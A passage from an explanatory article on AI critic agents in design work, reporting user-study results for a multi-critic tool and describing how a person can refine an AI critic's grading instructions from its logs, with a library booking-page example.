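| Study | Tool | Problems fixed in 20 minutes | Expert rating out of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Existing checker that lists problems | 7.96 | 4.30 |
| First | CritiqueCrew | 9.58 | 5.22 |
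| Second | CritiqueCrew with one general critic | 9.92 | 5.02 |
| Second | CritiqueCrew with three critics | 11.08 | 5.77 |

The designers also reported less mental effort with three critics than with one, though one designer found the extra viewpoints excessive for a simple task. The researchers chose the planted problems to cover the three critics' specialities, which may have favoured the three-critic version. That version also had a separate coordinator, so the gain can't be credited to the critics alone.

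Neither study included a loop that ran without a designer, so the results don't measure how much drift a person prevents. The participants were also improving somebody else's design and had no unstated wishes of their own to protect. And because a designer has to be present throughout, the agents can't be left to work overnight.

### Teaching the critic from its log

A designer can save time by correcting the critic's judgement once instead of fixing the same kind of mistake in every design. An Anthropic engineer read the critic's logs, adjusted its instructions, and eventually found its grading reasonable.

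For the library, two entries might lead to these corrections:

| Critic's log | Librarian's judgement | New instruction |
|---|---|---|
| "The cancel link is at the very bottom, but most visitors will find it. Pass." | Fail | Fail the page if the cancel link is not visible without scrolling |
| "Anyone can book without logging in. Fail." | Pass | Visitors must be able to book without an account |

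The first correction makes the critic stricter and the second makes it more lenient, so telling it to be tougher would have fixed the first mistake and made the second worse. The second correction also writes down a previously unstated wish, which belongs in the brief too, where the generator can see it.

A log can reveal only mistakes about things the critic examined. Anthropic's engineer found other problems by using the finished game maker. Nothing on the screen explained that users had to create characters before filling a level with them, and one level had a wall too high to jump over. So the librarian should use the page as well as read the log.

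Each new instruction can also change judgements that were already right. A sensible check would be to save the corrected cases and rerun the critic on all of them after every change, although Anthropic doesn't report doing this. The reruns take none of the librarian's time until the librarian's standards change and some saved answers become wrong.
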